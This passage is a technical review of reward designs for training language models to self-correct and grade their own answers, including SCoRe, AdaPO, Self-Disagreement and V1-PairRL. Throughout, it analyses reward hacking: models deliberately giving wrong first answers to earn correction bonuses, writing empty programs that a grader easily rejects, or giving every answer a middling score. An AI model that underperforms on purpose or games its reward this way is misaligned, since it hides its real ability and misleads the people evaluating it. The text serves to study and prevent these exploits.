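A c of 0.9 may look unrealistic. The SCoRe model fixed only 14.5% of its wrong first answers, and at that rate a correction would have to earn about 12 before a wrong start paid off. But that 14.5% comes from ordinary mistakes, mostly on questions that the model finds hard. If it can solve a question and writes a wrong answer anyway, the review only has to produce the answer that it could have given at the start. For such planted errors, c is roughly the model's normal accuracy on the question, which can be close to 1. The break-even reward drops quickly as c rises (here with h at 0.95):

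| Chance of fixing a wrong first answer (c) | Correction reward at which a wrong start breaks even |
|---|---|
| 0.145 | 12.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 |
| 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 |

In the last row, starting with a wrong answer earns more reward on average, even though a correction earns slightly less than keeping a right answer, because the review now fixes wrong answers more reliably than it keeps right ones. A developer who measures c on ordinary mistakes will underestimate the danger, which depends on how well the model can fix the easiest errors it can make.

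GRPO also makes the size of the premium almost irrelevant on easy questions. Suppose four sampled conversations all end with the right answer, but one begins with a wrong answer. If a correction earns 1.5 and a right first answer earns 1, the advantages are −0.58 for each conversation that started right and +1.73 for the one that started wrong. A reward of 1.01 for the correction would give practically the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. With no premium, the model would learn nothing from the question. Any premium therefore trains the model away from right first answers on a question it has already mastered.

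### Paying more for corrections, or for right answers kept

Wang, Guo and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model that reads images and text, with a fixed reward for each type of transition between the first and final answers. When correcting a wrong answer earned a larger reward than keeping a right one, first-answer accuracy on the validation set collapsed. They conclude that the model had learned to answer wrongly on purpose to collect the correction reward. When keeping a right answer earned more, first-answer accuracy did not collapse, but the final answers were barely better than the first ones.

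The direction of both results fits the inequality, but the published article omits the details needed to check it. The results are plotted as accuracy curves, without the two rewards or the accuracies before and after training in the text. The article also omits the number of runs behind the curves and how often the model corrected itself, so readers can't estimate h and c or tell how large a premium was needed. A drop in first-answer accuracy could also mean that the model had lost some of its ability, in which case its final answers should have become less accurate too. Tang and colleagues' second scores rule this out for the charts, but the article has no comparable figures for the collapsed run.

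An ablation in the same article comes close to testing equal rewards for right final answers. Wang and colleagues removed the part of their method that adjusts rewards during training, which left a reward of 1 for any right final answer and −1 for any wrong one. Over eight benchmarks, the trained model averaged 55.1% on its first answers and 53.8% after reviewing them, compared with 55.4% and 50.2% for the untrained model. Equal rewards thus left first-answer accuracy almost unchanged and made reviewing less harmful, though reviewing still lowered accuracy.

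Other groups have seen the exploit too. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* calls it "real" and reports that it occurred during the project, but gives no figures. Cho and colleagues saw it when they rewarded only improvement. That reward favors a wrong start most strongly, because the model can score above zero only if its first answer is wrong, and a wrong first answer never leads to a score below zero.

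### When the incentive exists but the model does not follow it

The reward that Cho and colleagues finally chose can still favor answering wrongly first. It scores the whole conversation as r₂ − 0.5r₁, where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the first and second answers. If programs simply pass or fail, the expected reward is h − 0.5 after a right first answer and c after a wrong one, where h is the chance that a right answer stays right and c is the chance that a wrong one gets corrected. With h at 0.95, a wrong first answer earns more whenever c is above 0.45, and the model should easily exceed that when it planted the error itself. Even so, first answers did not visibly get worse.

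A likely reason the trained model didn't learn the exploit is that most of the wrong first answers it sampled would have lost reward. It got 55.0% of problems wrong at first and then fixed a fifth of those (11.0% of all problems), so c was 0.20 on ordinary mistakes, well below the threshold. To learn the exploit, it would have had to make easily fixed errors often enough for training to reinforce them.

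Tang and colleagues' attempt to repair their reward is a similar case. They kept the 0.1 bonus but added half the first chart's score to the reward. Making the first chart worse by 0.01 would lower the reward by only 0.005, and if the model could undo the damage, it would get the full 0.1 bonus. Because the bonus was the same for any improvement, slightly spoiling the first chart should have raised the total reward substantially. The model did not learn to do this. Its first charts scored 85.0, and it improved only 2.2% of them because it had gone back to copying.

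In both cases the model apparently never found the exploit. That is weak protection, because a longer run, a higher sampling temperature or a more capable model could make the exploit easier to find with the same reward.

### Does SCoRe's bonus reach the first answer?

SCoRe's progress bonus, α(r₂ − r₁) with α = 10, pays heavily for corrections, so it looks like an obvious candidate for this exploit. Adding up the rewards for both turns gives:

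| Transition | Sum of both turns | With α = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1→1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0→1 | 1 + α | 11 |
| 1→0 | 1 − α | −9 |
| 0→0 | 0 | 0 |

If the review always produced a right answer, any α above 1 would give a wrong first answer more total reward than a right one. When the review can fail, the expected reward is (1+α)h + 1 − α for a right first answer and (1+α)c for a wrong one, where h is the probability that the review keeps a right answer and c is the probability that it corrects a wrong one. The trained SCoRe model kept 97.7% of its right answers, so with α = 10 a wrong first answer would earn more once c exceeded 0.16. The model corrected 14.5% of its ordinary mistakes, so even these would have earned nearly as much as right answers. Deliberate mistakes that it could reliably correct would have earned several times more.

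All this assumes that the sum also determines how training treats the first answer. The main objective in Kumar and colleagues' paper does add the two turns' rewards, but SCoRe credits each turn only with its own reward ("only the instantaneous reward", according to an appendix), so the bonus affects only the review. Cho and colleagues interpret SCoRe the same way.

The bonus did reach the first answer in the trial that passed 80% of the later reward back. If γ is the share passed back, the first answer receives credit for

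$$r_1 + \gamma\,[\,r_2 + \alpha(r_2 - r_1)\,] = (1-\gamma\alpha)\,r_1 + \gamma(1+\alpha)\,r_2.$$

For a given final answer, a correct first answer therefore lowers the total reward only if γα is greater than 1. In the trial, α was only 1 and γα was 0.8, so a correct first answer still added 0.2 to the reward. This may be why the model returned to copying instead of learning to answer wrongly first. The trial provides little evidence about the usual bonus, for which γα would have been 8 and every correct first answer would have lowered the reward by 7.

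### The missing term

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), which presents a method for adding bonuses without changing the best policy, discusses a simulated bicycle meant to ride to a goal. Its designers rewarded it for getting closer but didn't penalize it for moving away, so it learned to ride in small circles. A model that answers wrongly and then corrects itself does much the same, because it gets a bonus for returning to the right answer and no penalty for moving away from it.

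Their solution, potential-based reward shaping, gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays a bonus for every step according to the change:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here s′ is the next state and γ is the discount on later rewards. Over a whole run, the intermediate potentials cancel, so the agent cannot gain by taking a detour. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a bonus of this form never changes which policies are optimal, and that no other form guarantees this for every environment.

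SCoRe's bonus looks like such a difference, with a potential of α for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With γ = 1, though, the same rule would also have to pay for the step from no answer to the first answer. That payment is αr₁, and SCoRe's bonus lacks it. Adding it gives

$$\alpha r_1 + \alpha(r_2 - r_1) = \alpha r_2,$$

so the first answer no longer affects the total bonus. The summed rewards with α = 10 become 12 for 1→1, 11 for 0→1, 1 for 1→0 and 0 for 0→0. A wrong start would then pay only if the review were at least 9 percentage points better at fixing wrong answers than at keeping right ones.

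This repaired bonus still doesn't exactly meet the theorem's conditions, which require the potential to return to zero when the conversation ends. If it did, the bonuses for the two turns would be αr₁ and −αr₁, which sum to zero. A strictly potential-based bonus can help a model find a good policy sooner, but it can't make correcting more valuable than copying if the original reward ranks them equally. Keeping αr₂ at the end changes the objective by giving the final answer more weight.

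SCoRe avoids the problem in another way, by giving each turn credit only for its own reward. This makes γ effectively 0, so the formula reduces to −Φ(s). The first turn then needs no bonus, and the −αr₁ in the second turn is exactly the term the formula requires. The missing first-turn bonus matters only when SCoRe's second-turn bonus is combined with a single reward for the whole conversation, as in the usual multi-turn version of GRPO.

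### Other groups' results with SCoRe

Two groups trained larger models with SCoRe as a baseline for their own methods and got quite different results. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The averages cover eight benchmarks for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and nine for the other two models.

| Model and test | First answer, untrained | First answer, SCoRe | After SCoRe's review |
|---|---|---|---|
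| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, average | 55.4 | 51.8 | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MathVerse | 48.6 | 42.1 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MMMU | 54.3 | 39.4 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, average | 53.3 | 55.3 | not reported |
| Gemma-2 9B, average | 27.0 | 32.9 | not reported |

The Qwen2.5-VL figures come from Wang and colleagues, whose SCoRe model gave worse first answers than the untrained model on seven of eight benchmarks. About three-quarters of the total drop came from two benchmarks, MathVerse (mathematics with diagrams) and MMMU (university-level questions with images). The other figures come from *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, in which first answers improved on all nine benchmarks for Qwen3-8B and on average for Gemma-2 9B. That paper tests second answers by giving the model an opposing argument, so it doesn't show whether SCoRe's own review worked.

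The final answers from Qwen2.5-VL mostly don't fit the exploit, although the losses resemble it. A model that planted errors it could fix should have recovered the lost accuracy in its second answers, but these were still 9.0 points below the untrained model's first answers on MMMU and 4.0 points below on MathVerse. General damage to the model, or answers in a form the checker could not read, would explain this better. The results on WeMath, another mathematics benchmark, fit the exploit more closely. Accuracy there rose from 60.4% to 68.0% on review, almost the 68.8% that an ordinary GRPO model reached on its first answer. However, a real gain in self-correction would look the same.

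Differences in implementation could account for much of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues' own method uses GRPO with one advantage per conversation, and the main text of their article gives no settings for their version of SCoRe. If they trained it in the same way, the first answer also received credit for the bonus. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* describes its rewards as "per turn, with no discounting across turns", which could mean that earlier turns get credit for none of the later reward or for all of it. The improved first answers make "none" much more likely, because with full credit γα would have been 10.

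The training data and training length also differed. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* used only questions that the untrained model solved in more than 5% and at most 60% of its attempts. That excluded the easy questions, on which a deliberately wrong first answer gains the most reward. Training lasted 250 steps for Qwen3-8B and 100 for Gemma-2 9B, compared with 3,000 in Kumar and colleagues' mathematics run, so any harmful drift had less time to develop.

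Even in the favourable results, Gemma averaged 32.9%, about 4 points below the 37.0% that the same model reached when trained on single answers, and its score varied a lot between the three training runs (a standard deviation of 3.7 points). About 5% of its first attempts during training were in an unusable format, compared with under 2% for every other method. Noise from the bonus may have contributed. A review that keeps a right answer earns 1 and one that fixes a wrong answer earns 11, and SCoRe's updates here compared each sample with seven others for the same question. A review that kept a right answer could therefore count as below average just because another conversation had started with a wrong answer and fixed it. Such errors cancel out over many samples, but they make short runs less reliable.

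Cho and colleagues' attempts with smaller models failed in another way. Besides Qwen2.5-1.5B, they tried Llama-3.2-1B, which left its program unchanged in 99% of the cases where the second answer was wrong. Its reward soon fell to zero in SCoRe's first stage. Removing the strong penalty on the first answer had rescued the Qwen model, but the Llama model eventually collapsed even without the penalty. Cho and colleagues suspect the all-or-nothing reward caused this, since a model that almost never passes every test gets hardly any signal to learn from. The Llama model never earned the reward for corrections, so its collapse did not come from exploiting that reward.

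## Can rewards be set so that answering and reviewing improve together?

To improve both the first answer and the revised one, a reward must encourage careful reviewing without encouraging a wrong first answer. A fixed bonus for corrections fails once the model can introduce a mistake and reliably fix it.

An alternative is to give the same reward for correcting a wrong answer as for keeping a right one, and to penalize bad reviews. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) do this in *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, where a model searches for documents to answer a question, then reviews its search and either accepts it or continues. Correcting a wrong answer and keeping a right one both earn 1, staying wrong earns −0.1, and losing a right answer earns −2. They made the first two rewards equal so that the model would gain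 nothing by answering wrongly first.

Equal payments would not have guaranteed that, because the −2 penalty applies only to conversations that start with a right answer, which makes a right start riskier. The full reward is

$$R = r_{\text{final}}\;0.8^{\,n-1} + 0.5\,r_{\text{transition}},$$

where n is the number of reviews. Suppose that r_final is 1 for a right final answer and 0 otherwise, and that the model keeps 95% of its right answers. A right start accepted on the first review earns 1.5 and a lost one earns −1, for an average of 1.375. If the reward did not shrink with extra reviews, a wrong start would be worth more once the model could fix over 92% of such errors. But a correction normally needs a second review to accept it, so it earns only 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3. The charge for extra reviews therefore protects the first answer in a way that equal payments alone do not.

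Across ten benchmarks, a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained this way answered 42.9% of questions correctly, compared with 34.5% for the best of the other search methods. The model does not review its work at test time, so the gain comes from better first answers. Practice at reviewing can evidently improve answering, although these scores do not measure the quality of the reviews. The balance of rewards also mattered, since when Lee and colleagues cut the weight on the transition reward from 0.5 to 0.2, the validation score reached 55.5 and then fell to 42.6 by the end of training.

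### AdaPO: rewards that follow the error rate

Wang and colleagues, whose fixed rewards led either to a collapse in first answers or to reviews that barely helped, proposed changing the rewards from question to question. Their method, AdaPO (Adaptive Policy Optimization), computes an error rate P for each question, which is the share of sampled first answers that are wrong. Each reward is a base of 1 or −1 plus a term that depends on P:

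$$R(1\to1) = 1 - (P - 0.6), \qquad R(0\to1) = 1 + (P - 0.6),$$

$$R(1\to0) = -1 + 0.5P, \qquad R(0\to0) = -1 - 0.5P.$$

A grid search gave the threshold of 0.6. The scaling factors (1 and 0.5) follow from a worked example in the article's overview figure. The hyperparameter table in the preprint by Wang and colleagues reverses the signs of the first two, which would give corrections the largest rewards on easy questions. This contradicts the equations and is probably a misprint, but it could mislead anyone reproducing the method.

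| Transition | Reward at P = 0.5 | Reward at P = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1→1 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 0→1 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 1→0 | −0.75 | −0.6 |
| 0→0 | −1.25 | −1.4 |

These rewards create a stronger incentive to fix errors during review when questions are hard. After a wrong first answer, a right final answer earns 2.15 more than a wrong one at P = 0.5 and 2.6 more at P = 0.8. After a right first answer, the difference falls from 1.85 at P = 0.5 to 1.4 at P = 0.8. The penalty for changing a right answer to a wrong one is also smaller than the penalty for being wrong both times. Wang and colleagues reduced the penalty for losing a right answer on hard questions so that it would not discourage right first answers there.

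If the review again keeps 95% of right answers and fixes 90% of wrong ones, then at P = 0.5 a right first answer is worth 1.01 and a wrong one 0.69. The right answer would be worth more even if the model fixed every error. At P = 0.8, a right first answer is worth 0.73 and a wrong one 0.94. At that value of P, a wrong first answer is worth more whenever the model can fix more than 82% of its wrong answers.

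On a truly hard question the model will rarely reach 82%, because it can't reliably find the right answer at all. The danger lies in questions where most first answers are wrong but easy to fix. There the reward favours a wrong start, and AdaPO relies on a KL penalty to hold the first answer in place. The penalty has separate weights for the first answer (β₁) and the review (β₂):

$$\beta_1 = 0.01\,\max\big(R(0\to1) - R(1\to1),\,0\big) + 0.001,$$

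$$\beta_2 = 0.01\,\max\big(R(1\to1) - R(0\to1),\,0\big) + 0.001.$$

At P = 0.8, where corrections earn more reward, β₁ is 0.005 and β₂ is 0.001, which keeps the first answer closer to the reference model. At P = 0.5, where keeping a right answer earns more, β₁ is 0.001 and β₂ is 0.003. This keeps the review closer to the reference model and is meant to stop it from learning simply to repeat the first answer.

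### Deliberate mistakes raise the error rate

AdaPO uses P as a measure of difficulty, but P counts every wrong first answer, whatever caused it. If a model began to answer an easy question wrongly on purpose, P would rise, and so would the reward for correcting the mistake.

With the same 95% and 90%, the formulas give right and wrong starts equal value at P ≈ 0.68. Below that point, training favours right starts and pushes P back down. Above it, training favours wrong starts and pushes P up further. Wang and colleagues sample eight conversations per question, so at least six would have to start wrong before training favoured wrong starts. A few deliberate mistakes on an easy question would therefore lose reward. This is a clear improvement on a fixed premium, where even one wrong start in a group can get a large positive advantage.

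Little would bring back a model that crossed the line. Each conversation would earn 1.6 if the model's first answers were always right and it kept them, and 1.4 if they were always wrong and it fixed them. The honest policy earns more, but this difference doesn't affect GRPO's updates, because GRPO only compares conversations in the same group, and these all share one value of P.

The KL penalty also looks too weak to prevent a shift toward wrong first answers. Moving first answers from 5% wrong to 95% wrong produces a KL divergence of at least 2.65. At P = 0.95 the weight β₁ is 0.008, so the penalty would be about 0.02, while GRPO scales the rewards to a standard deviation of 1. The actual divergence would be larger because the wording of the answers would also change, but it would have to be many times larger for the penalty to outweigh the reward.

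AdaPO's data filter may protect better against planted errors. During training, it drops groups whose rewards are all equal, and the preprint's appendix bases this reward on the final answer alone. Taken literally, this rule drops any group in which every final answer is right, even if some first answers were wrong. Training then could not reinforce planted errors on questions where the review always succeeds.

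### What AdaPO gained

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and then removed parts of the method one at a time. The figures are average accuracies over eight benchmarks.

| Training | First answer | Final answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 50.2 | −5.2 |
| GRPO | 57.0 | 55.8 | −1.2 |
| AdaPO | 57.6 | 60.2 | +2.6 |
| AdaPO without the adaptive KL penalty | 56.2 | 58.6 | +2.4 |
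| AdaPO without the adaptive reward | 55.1 | 53.8 | −1.3 |
| AdaPO without data filtering | 54.3 | 57.5 | +3.2 |

With AdaPO, reviewing raised accuracy on all eight benchmarks, by between 1.4 and 4.3 points. First answers were more accurate than the untrained model's on seven of the eight, though on one by only 0.1 points. On AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams, first-answer accuracy fell from 83.9% to 81.6%, but the review raised it to 85.5%. Reviewing lowers the GRPO model's accuracy, but someone using that model could skip the review and get 57.0%, so the fairest estimate of AdaPO's advantage over it is 3.2 points.

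The run without the adaptive KL penalty is the best available check on whether the model learns to make deliberate mistakes. Its first answers averaged 56.2%, which is 1.4 points lower than with the penalty but still above the untrained model. Deliberate mistakes should have widened the gap between first and final answers, but the gap narrowed slightly because the final answers fell even more. The self-reinforcing loop therefore probably didn't start. This is reassuring about the adaptive reward, but it means the run didn't test whether the penalty can prevent the exploit. The run without data filtering looks a little more like the exploit, with worse first answers and a wider gap. But its final answers were also 2.7 points worse, so less useful training data would explain the results just as well.

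The adaptive reward made the largest difference to final-answer accuracy, which averaged 53.8% without it and 60.2% with it. This comparison slightly overstates its effect, because removing the adaptive reward also stops the KL penalty from adapting. Correcting a wrong answer then earns the same as keeping a right one, so β₁ and β₂ both stay at 0.001. Removing only the adaptive penalty gave 58.6%, so the adaptive reward accounts for about 4.8 of the 6.4 points.

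The comparisons with other methods are less reliable. According to the appendix, Wang and colleagues ran SCoRe with α = 10 and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, forty times the rate they used for AdaPO. The learning rate sets the size of each update, and updates that large could have damaged the model without any reward hacking. This may be why the model's first-answer accuracy fell under SCoRe. GRPO's learning rate was four times AdaPO's. Wang and colleagues also don't report how much results varied across training runs, so it is hard to know how far to trust differences of one or two points.

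### Taking the first answer out of the update

A stricter safeguard is to stop training the first answer while the model learns to review. Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026) adopted it in *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* after a model that writes both answers in one response began making deliberate errors to correct. The reward was 1 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.75 for keeping a right one, 0 for staying wrong and −0.25 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. If the model keeps 95% of its right answers, starting wrong gives a higher expected reward once it can fix more than 70% of its errors. After about 200 training steps, the model reasoned correctly but wrote a wrong first answer, then made a trivial correction. Its final answers later got worse too.

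Ding and colleagues then kept almost the same reward but excluded the first answer's tokens from the policy update and added a KL penalty to limit changes to that answer. The final answers gradually became better than the first ones, and training stayed stable. This supports the view that an extra reward for corrections is dangerous mainly when it also trains the first answer. The comparison isn't clean, because they also created extra training examples by pairing first answers from some samples with second answers from others. In a later stage, they trained the first answer again, but only on samples where its reward did not conflict with the reward for the correction.

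### A model that argues with itself

In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Soheil Abbasloo and Peng Cheng of Microsoft Research describe Self-Disagreement, a method that gives the review a specific opposing answer to judge. The model first answers a question. In a separate context, it then argues against that answer, whether or not the answer seems right. Back in the original conversation, it judges whether the opposing answer is correct and gives a final answer. Training updates the model on the first answer, the judgment and the final answer, but not on the opposing argument, so the model isn't directly rewarded for arguing badly against itself.

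The reward for the whole conversation is

$$R = \beta\,c_{\text{final}} + 0.4\,c_{\text{ruling}} + c_{\text{first}} - 0.5\,(\text{right answer lost}) - 0.5\,(\text{valid challenge refused}).$$

Each c is 1 if that part is correct and 0 otherwise. The first penalty applies when a right first answer becomes a wrong final answer. The second applies when the first answer is wrong and the opposing answer is right, but the final answer is still wrong. The weight β is normally 1, but rises to 2 when both the first and opposing answers are wrong, because the model then has to find the right answer by itself. If the first answer or the ruling is unreadable, the reward for the whole conversation is −0.75.

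| First answer | Opposing answer | Final answer | Reward if ruling is right | Reward if ruling is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | either | right | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| right | either | wrong | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| wrong | right | right | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| wrong | right | wrong | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| wrong | wrong | right | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 0.4 | 0 |

A model that starts with a wrong answer and recovers earns at most 2.4, the same as for keeping a right answer, if the opposing argument is wrong, and only 1.4 if the argument is right. In training, the opposing argument reached the right answer in 38% of the cases where the first answer was wrong. At that rate, a wrong start would average 2.02 even if the model always recovered and always ruled correctly. A right start that the model keeps 95% of the time is worth about 2.3. Planted errors would probably average less than 2.02, because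 an argument against an obvious mistake is likely to be right.

Penalizing the model for abandoning a right first answer is safe because that answer earns separate credit. Even a right first answer that the model later abandons earns at least 0.5, more than any wrong first answer that the model never corrects.

Doubling the reward seems to have had little effect. On questions where both Qwen3-8B's first answer and the challenger's were wrong, the model found the right answer 3.5% of the time before training and 4.3% after.

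### Better at holding on, worse at giving way

Abbasloo and Cheng trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B and tested both on nine public benchmarks, with each model facing its own opposing argument.

| Model and training | First answer | Final answer after challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 53.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, rewarded for a single answer | 54.1 | 50.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, SCoRe | 55.3 | 53.2 |
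| Qwen3-8B, Self-Disagreement | 55.6 | 55.9 |
| Gemma-2 9B, untrained | 27.0 | 19.9 |
| Gemma-2 9B, rewarded for a single answer | 37.0 | 23.1 |
| Gemma-2 9B, SCoRe | 32.9 | 31.5 |
| Gemma-2 9B, Self-Disagreement | 36.9 | 37.8 |

First-answer accuracy and accuracy under challenge rose together on both models, but the final answers were only 0.3 and 0.9 points better than the first ones. The trained models would have scored nearly as well if they had ignored their own objections and kept their first answers. Most of the benefit came from the models no longer abandoning correct answers when challenged.

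In a stricter test, Abbasloo and Cheng took the untrained model's first answers to 327 questions, along with arguments against them from 17 outside challengers, and gave the same exchanges to every version of the model. "Holds" is how often the model ended up right when the first answer was right and the challenger was wrong. "Yields" is how often it ended up right when the first answer was wrong and the challenger was right.

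| Model | Holds | Yields | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 53.4 | 84.0 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, Self-Disagreement | 89.4 | 58.3 | 73.8 |
| Gemma-2 9B, untrained | 24.8 | 93.2 | 59.0 |
| Gemma-2 9B, Self-Disagreement | 89.4 | 63.0 | 76.2 |

Training made both models much better at resisting bad arguments and much worse at accepting good ones. The mean of the two rates rose, so the models also got better at telling good arguments from bad, but on Qwen3-8B that improvement (5.1 points) is small compared with the shift towards keeping its answers. Whether the shift helps depends on the challenges a model faces. At these rates, the trained Qwen model does better than the untrained one if it meets at least 7 invalid challenges to its right answers for every 10 valid challenges to its wrong ones. Gemma needs about 5 for every 10. Training can also hurt against a strong challenger. When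 each model defended its own first answers against GPT-5.6-sol, the untrained Gemma ended up right 76.3% of the time and the trained one 72.3%.

Changing the penalty for refusing valid challenges can shift this balance, but it didn't clearly improve the model's judgement. Raising the penalty's weight from 0.5 to 2 made Qwen3-8B yield more (64.8%) and hold less (84.1%), while the mean hardly changed (74.5%). Rewarding correct rulings had the opposite effect. The full method held 6.2 points more often and yielded 7.6 points less often than a version that had to give a ruling but got no reward for a correct one, again with almost the same mean.

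In training runs on Qwen3-8B, a plain reward for correct first and final answers led to 68.2% accuracy after challenge. Adding both penalties, the doubled reward and a stricter format rule, without requiring the model to judge the opposing argument, lowered this to 59.9%. Requiring and rewarding that judgment raised it to 72.2%. First-answer accuracy stayed between 68.2% and 71.0% in all these runs. Making the model judge the opposing argument before answering seems to matter more than the penalties, although one run per reward is weak evidence. *ReCrit* (2026) applies a similar idea to scientific questions. It bases its reward on changes in correctness after criticism and treats losing a right answer as sycophancy (undue agreement with the critic).

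The content of the opposing argument also matters. The full method raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy under challenge on the nine benchmarks by 5.9 points, but the gain was only 2.7 points when a fixed passage of vague criticism replaced the opposing argument in training. Using arguments from the larger Qwen3-14B raised accuracy by 5.1 points, so a stronger opponent gave no extra benefit.

### What the two designs cost

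AdaPO needs no extra samples during training to measure P, because GRPO already produces a group of conversations for each question. It does need extra samples before training, to remove questions that the original model always or never answers correctly in both turns. Tuning may take more work than this sampling, because developers must choose the threshold, four scaling factors and the strength of the KL penalty. A threshold found by grid search on one model and dataset may not suit another.

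Self-Disagreement generates three pieces of text per conversation instead of two. Abbasloo and Cheng sampled 32 answers to each of 2,629 questions, about 84,000 in all, and kept the 476 questions of suitable difficulty for training Qwen3-8B. The method has no adaptive threshold, but it has at least as many weights to set. The trained model can answer a question without a second model or an opposing argument, though most of its advantage appears only when someone disagrees with it.

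Both methods need reference answers during training. AdaPO uses them to check both answers and to compute P, and Self-Disagreement uses them to decide whether the opposing answer was right. Neither method works directly for essays or advice, which have no reference answers.

The evidence also comes from small models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters for AdaPO and 8 to 14 billion for Self-Disagreement. Stronger models may have less to gain. Before training, Qwen3-14B abandoned right answers because of its own objections on only 1.8% of questions, and Self-Disagreement raised its accuracy under challenge from 71.1% to 73.4%. Gemma 3 12B rose from 53.0% to 68.1%. AdaPO's rewards could also work less well for stronger models. If a model keeps right answers and fixes wrong ones 99% of the time, starting with a wrong answer becomes advantageous at an error rate of about 0.60 instead of 0.68. In a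 group of eight first answers, five would have to be wrong instead of six.

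## What goes wrong when a model is rewarded both for answering and for grading its answers?

A model rewarded for accurate grades can gain by writing answers that are easy to grade, and obviously wrong answers are the easiest. An empty program, for example, clearly fails its tests, while a long and plausible one may contain a bug that is hard to spot. On hard questions, a reward for accurate grades can therefore work against a reward for correct answers.

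Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an accurate grade earns another 1, and training credits both rewards to the answer. The model solves a hard problem 10% of the time. As a grader, it accepts all its right answers but also 40% of its wrong ones, so 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 64% of its grades are accurate. An honest attempt earns 0.10 + 0.64 = 0.74 on average. A blank page earns more, 0 + 1 = 1, because the grader always correctly rejects it.

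If a is the chance that an honest attempt is right, g the chance that its grade is accurate, and λ the weight on grading, the blank page earns more whenever

$$\lambda\,(1-g) > a.$$

With λ = 1, a blank page earns more than an honest attempt only if the grader errs more often than the solver succeeds. A grader that rejected every answer would err in only 10% of cases here, so the blank page would earn no more than an honest attempt. Better grading can therefore remove the incentive to submit a blank page, while a larger λ strengthens it. With λ = 2, the blank page earns more unless at least 95% of grades are accurate.

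Untrained models can easily grade badly enough for this to matter. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming problem for which Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote 16 solutions and graded them one at a time. The model gave 12 of them the top score, but only 4 were right, so at least 8 of the 16 grades were badly wrong.

### Training one model to solve and to judge

Singh and colleagues' method, V1-PairRL, trains a single model to write programs and to compare them in pairs. Its objective adds the two tasks together:

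$$J(\theta) = J_{\text{Gen}}(\theta) + \lambda\,J_{\text{PairVerif}}(\theta), \qquad \lambda = 1.$$

For each problem, the model writes four solutions, and each earns 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. The model then receives pairs of these solutions and scores each solution from 1 to 10, which the training program rescales to a number v between 0 and 1. If y is 1 for a right solution and 0 for a wrong one, the grading reward for a pair is

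$$r_{\text{verif}} = \tfrac12 \sum_{i \in \{A,B\}} \mathbb{1}\big(|v_i - y_i| \le 0.2\big)\,\big(1 - |v_i - y_i|\big).$$

A score earns nothing unless it lies within 0.2 of the truth. There is no KL penalty.

Singh and colleagues warn that simpler versions of their method can lead to two kinds of reward hacking. In the "empty solution loop", the grader trains on pairs of wrong solutions, and the solver may start writing empty or trivially wrong programs because the grader can easily reject them. To prevent this, they train the grader only on pairs that contain at least one right solution. In the "safe bet collapse", the grader gives every solution a middling score such as 0.5, which doesn't distinguish right solutions from wrong ones. The 0.2 threshold is meant to prevent that. They give no figures for how often empty programs or middling scores appeared.

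With both countermeasures in place, combined training improved the solutions themselves. V1-PairRL's first-attempt accuracy was higher than that of a model trained only to write programs, by 2.9 and 2.7 points on two versions of LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, and by 8.7 points on CodeContests. It achieved this even though it trained on only four solutions per problem, compared with eight for the other model, because its other four samples went to grading.

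Grading in pairs also worked better than grading one solution at a time. When each model wrote 16 solutions and chose one by its own grades, V1-PairRL scored 53.9% on the older LiveCodeBench set, against 47.4% for a model trained to grade solutions individually. V1-PairRL also did better on all three benchmarks when it learned to grade solutions written during training rather than ones collected beforehand.

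### Does the grading reward reach the answer?

The blank page wins in the example above because the grading reward also goes to the answer. V1-PairRL seems to keep the two separate. It grades in a separate call to the model, with the solutions already in the prompt, so the grading reward changes the probabilities of the tokens in the comparison and the scores. The solutions have their own advantages, which depend only on the tests. On this description, an empty program gets no reward for being easy to reject.

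Singh and colleagues' explanation, that the solver degrades to make grading easier, therefore can't work directly. It could still work indirectly through the shared weights, since every update to the grader also changes the solver. The appendix contains some evidence for this. In the version that grades solutions one at a time, removing the 0.2 threshold made solution-writing collapse, even though the threshold affects only the grading reward.

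Shared weights could also produce the loop without any preference for easy grading. When all four solutions to a problem are wrong, they earn equal rewards, so the solver learns nothing from that problem. If pairs of wrong solutions still train the grader, the whole update for that problem comes from grading, and nothing corrects the solver. The initial decline could have an unrelated cause. In one early run, the model wrote so many comments in its code that it hit the length limit, earned no reward and collapsed. The researchers stopped this by adding a line to the prompt forbidding such comments.

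The pairing rule fits this account better than the original account. It turns off grading updates on problems where every solution failed. If answers did earn credit for their grades, the rule would be a weak defence, because an empty program next to a working one is about the easiest pair to grade.

Developers who copy the method need to worry about the inequality above if answers and grades share one advantage, as they do when a model writes both in a single response. If answers and grades share only the model's weights, developers can lower λ, add a KL penalty or train a separate grader.

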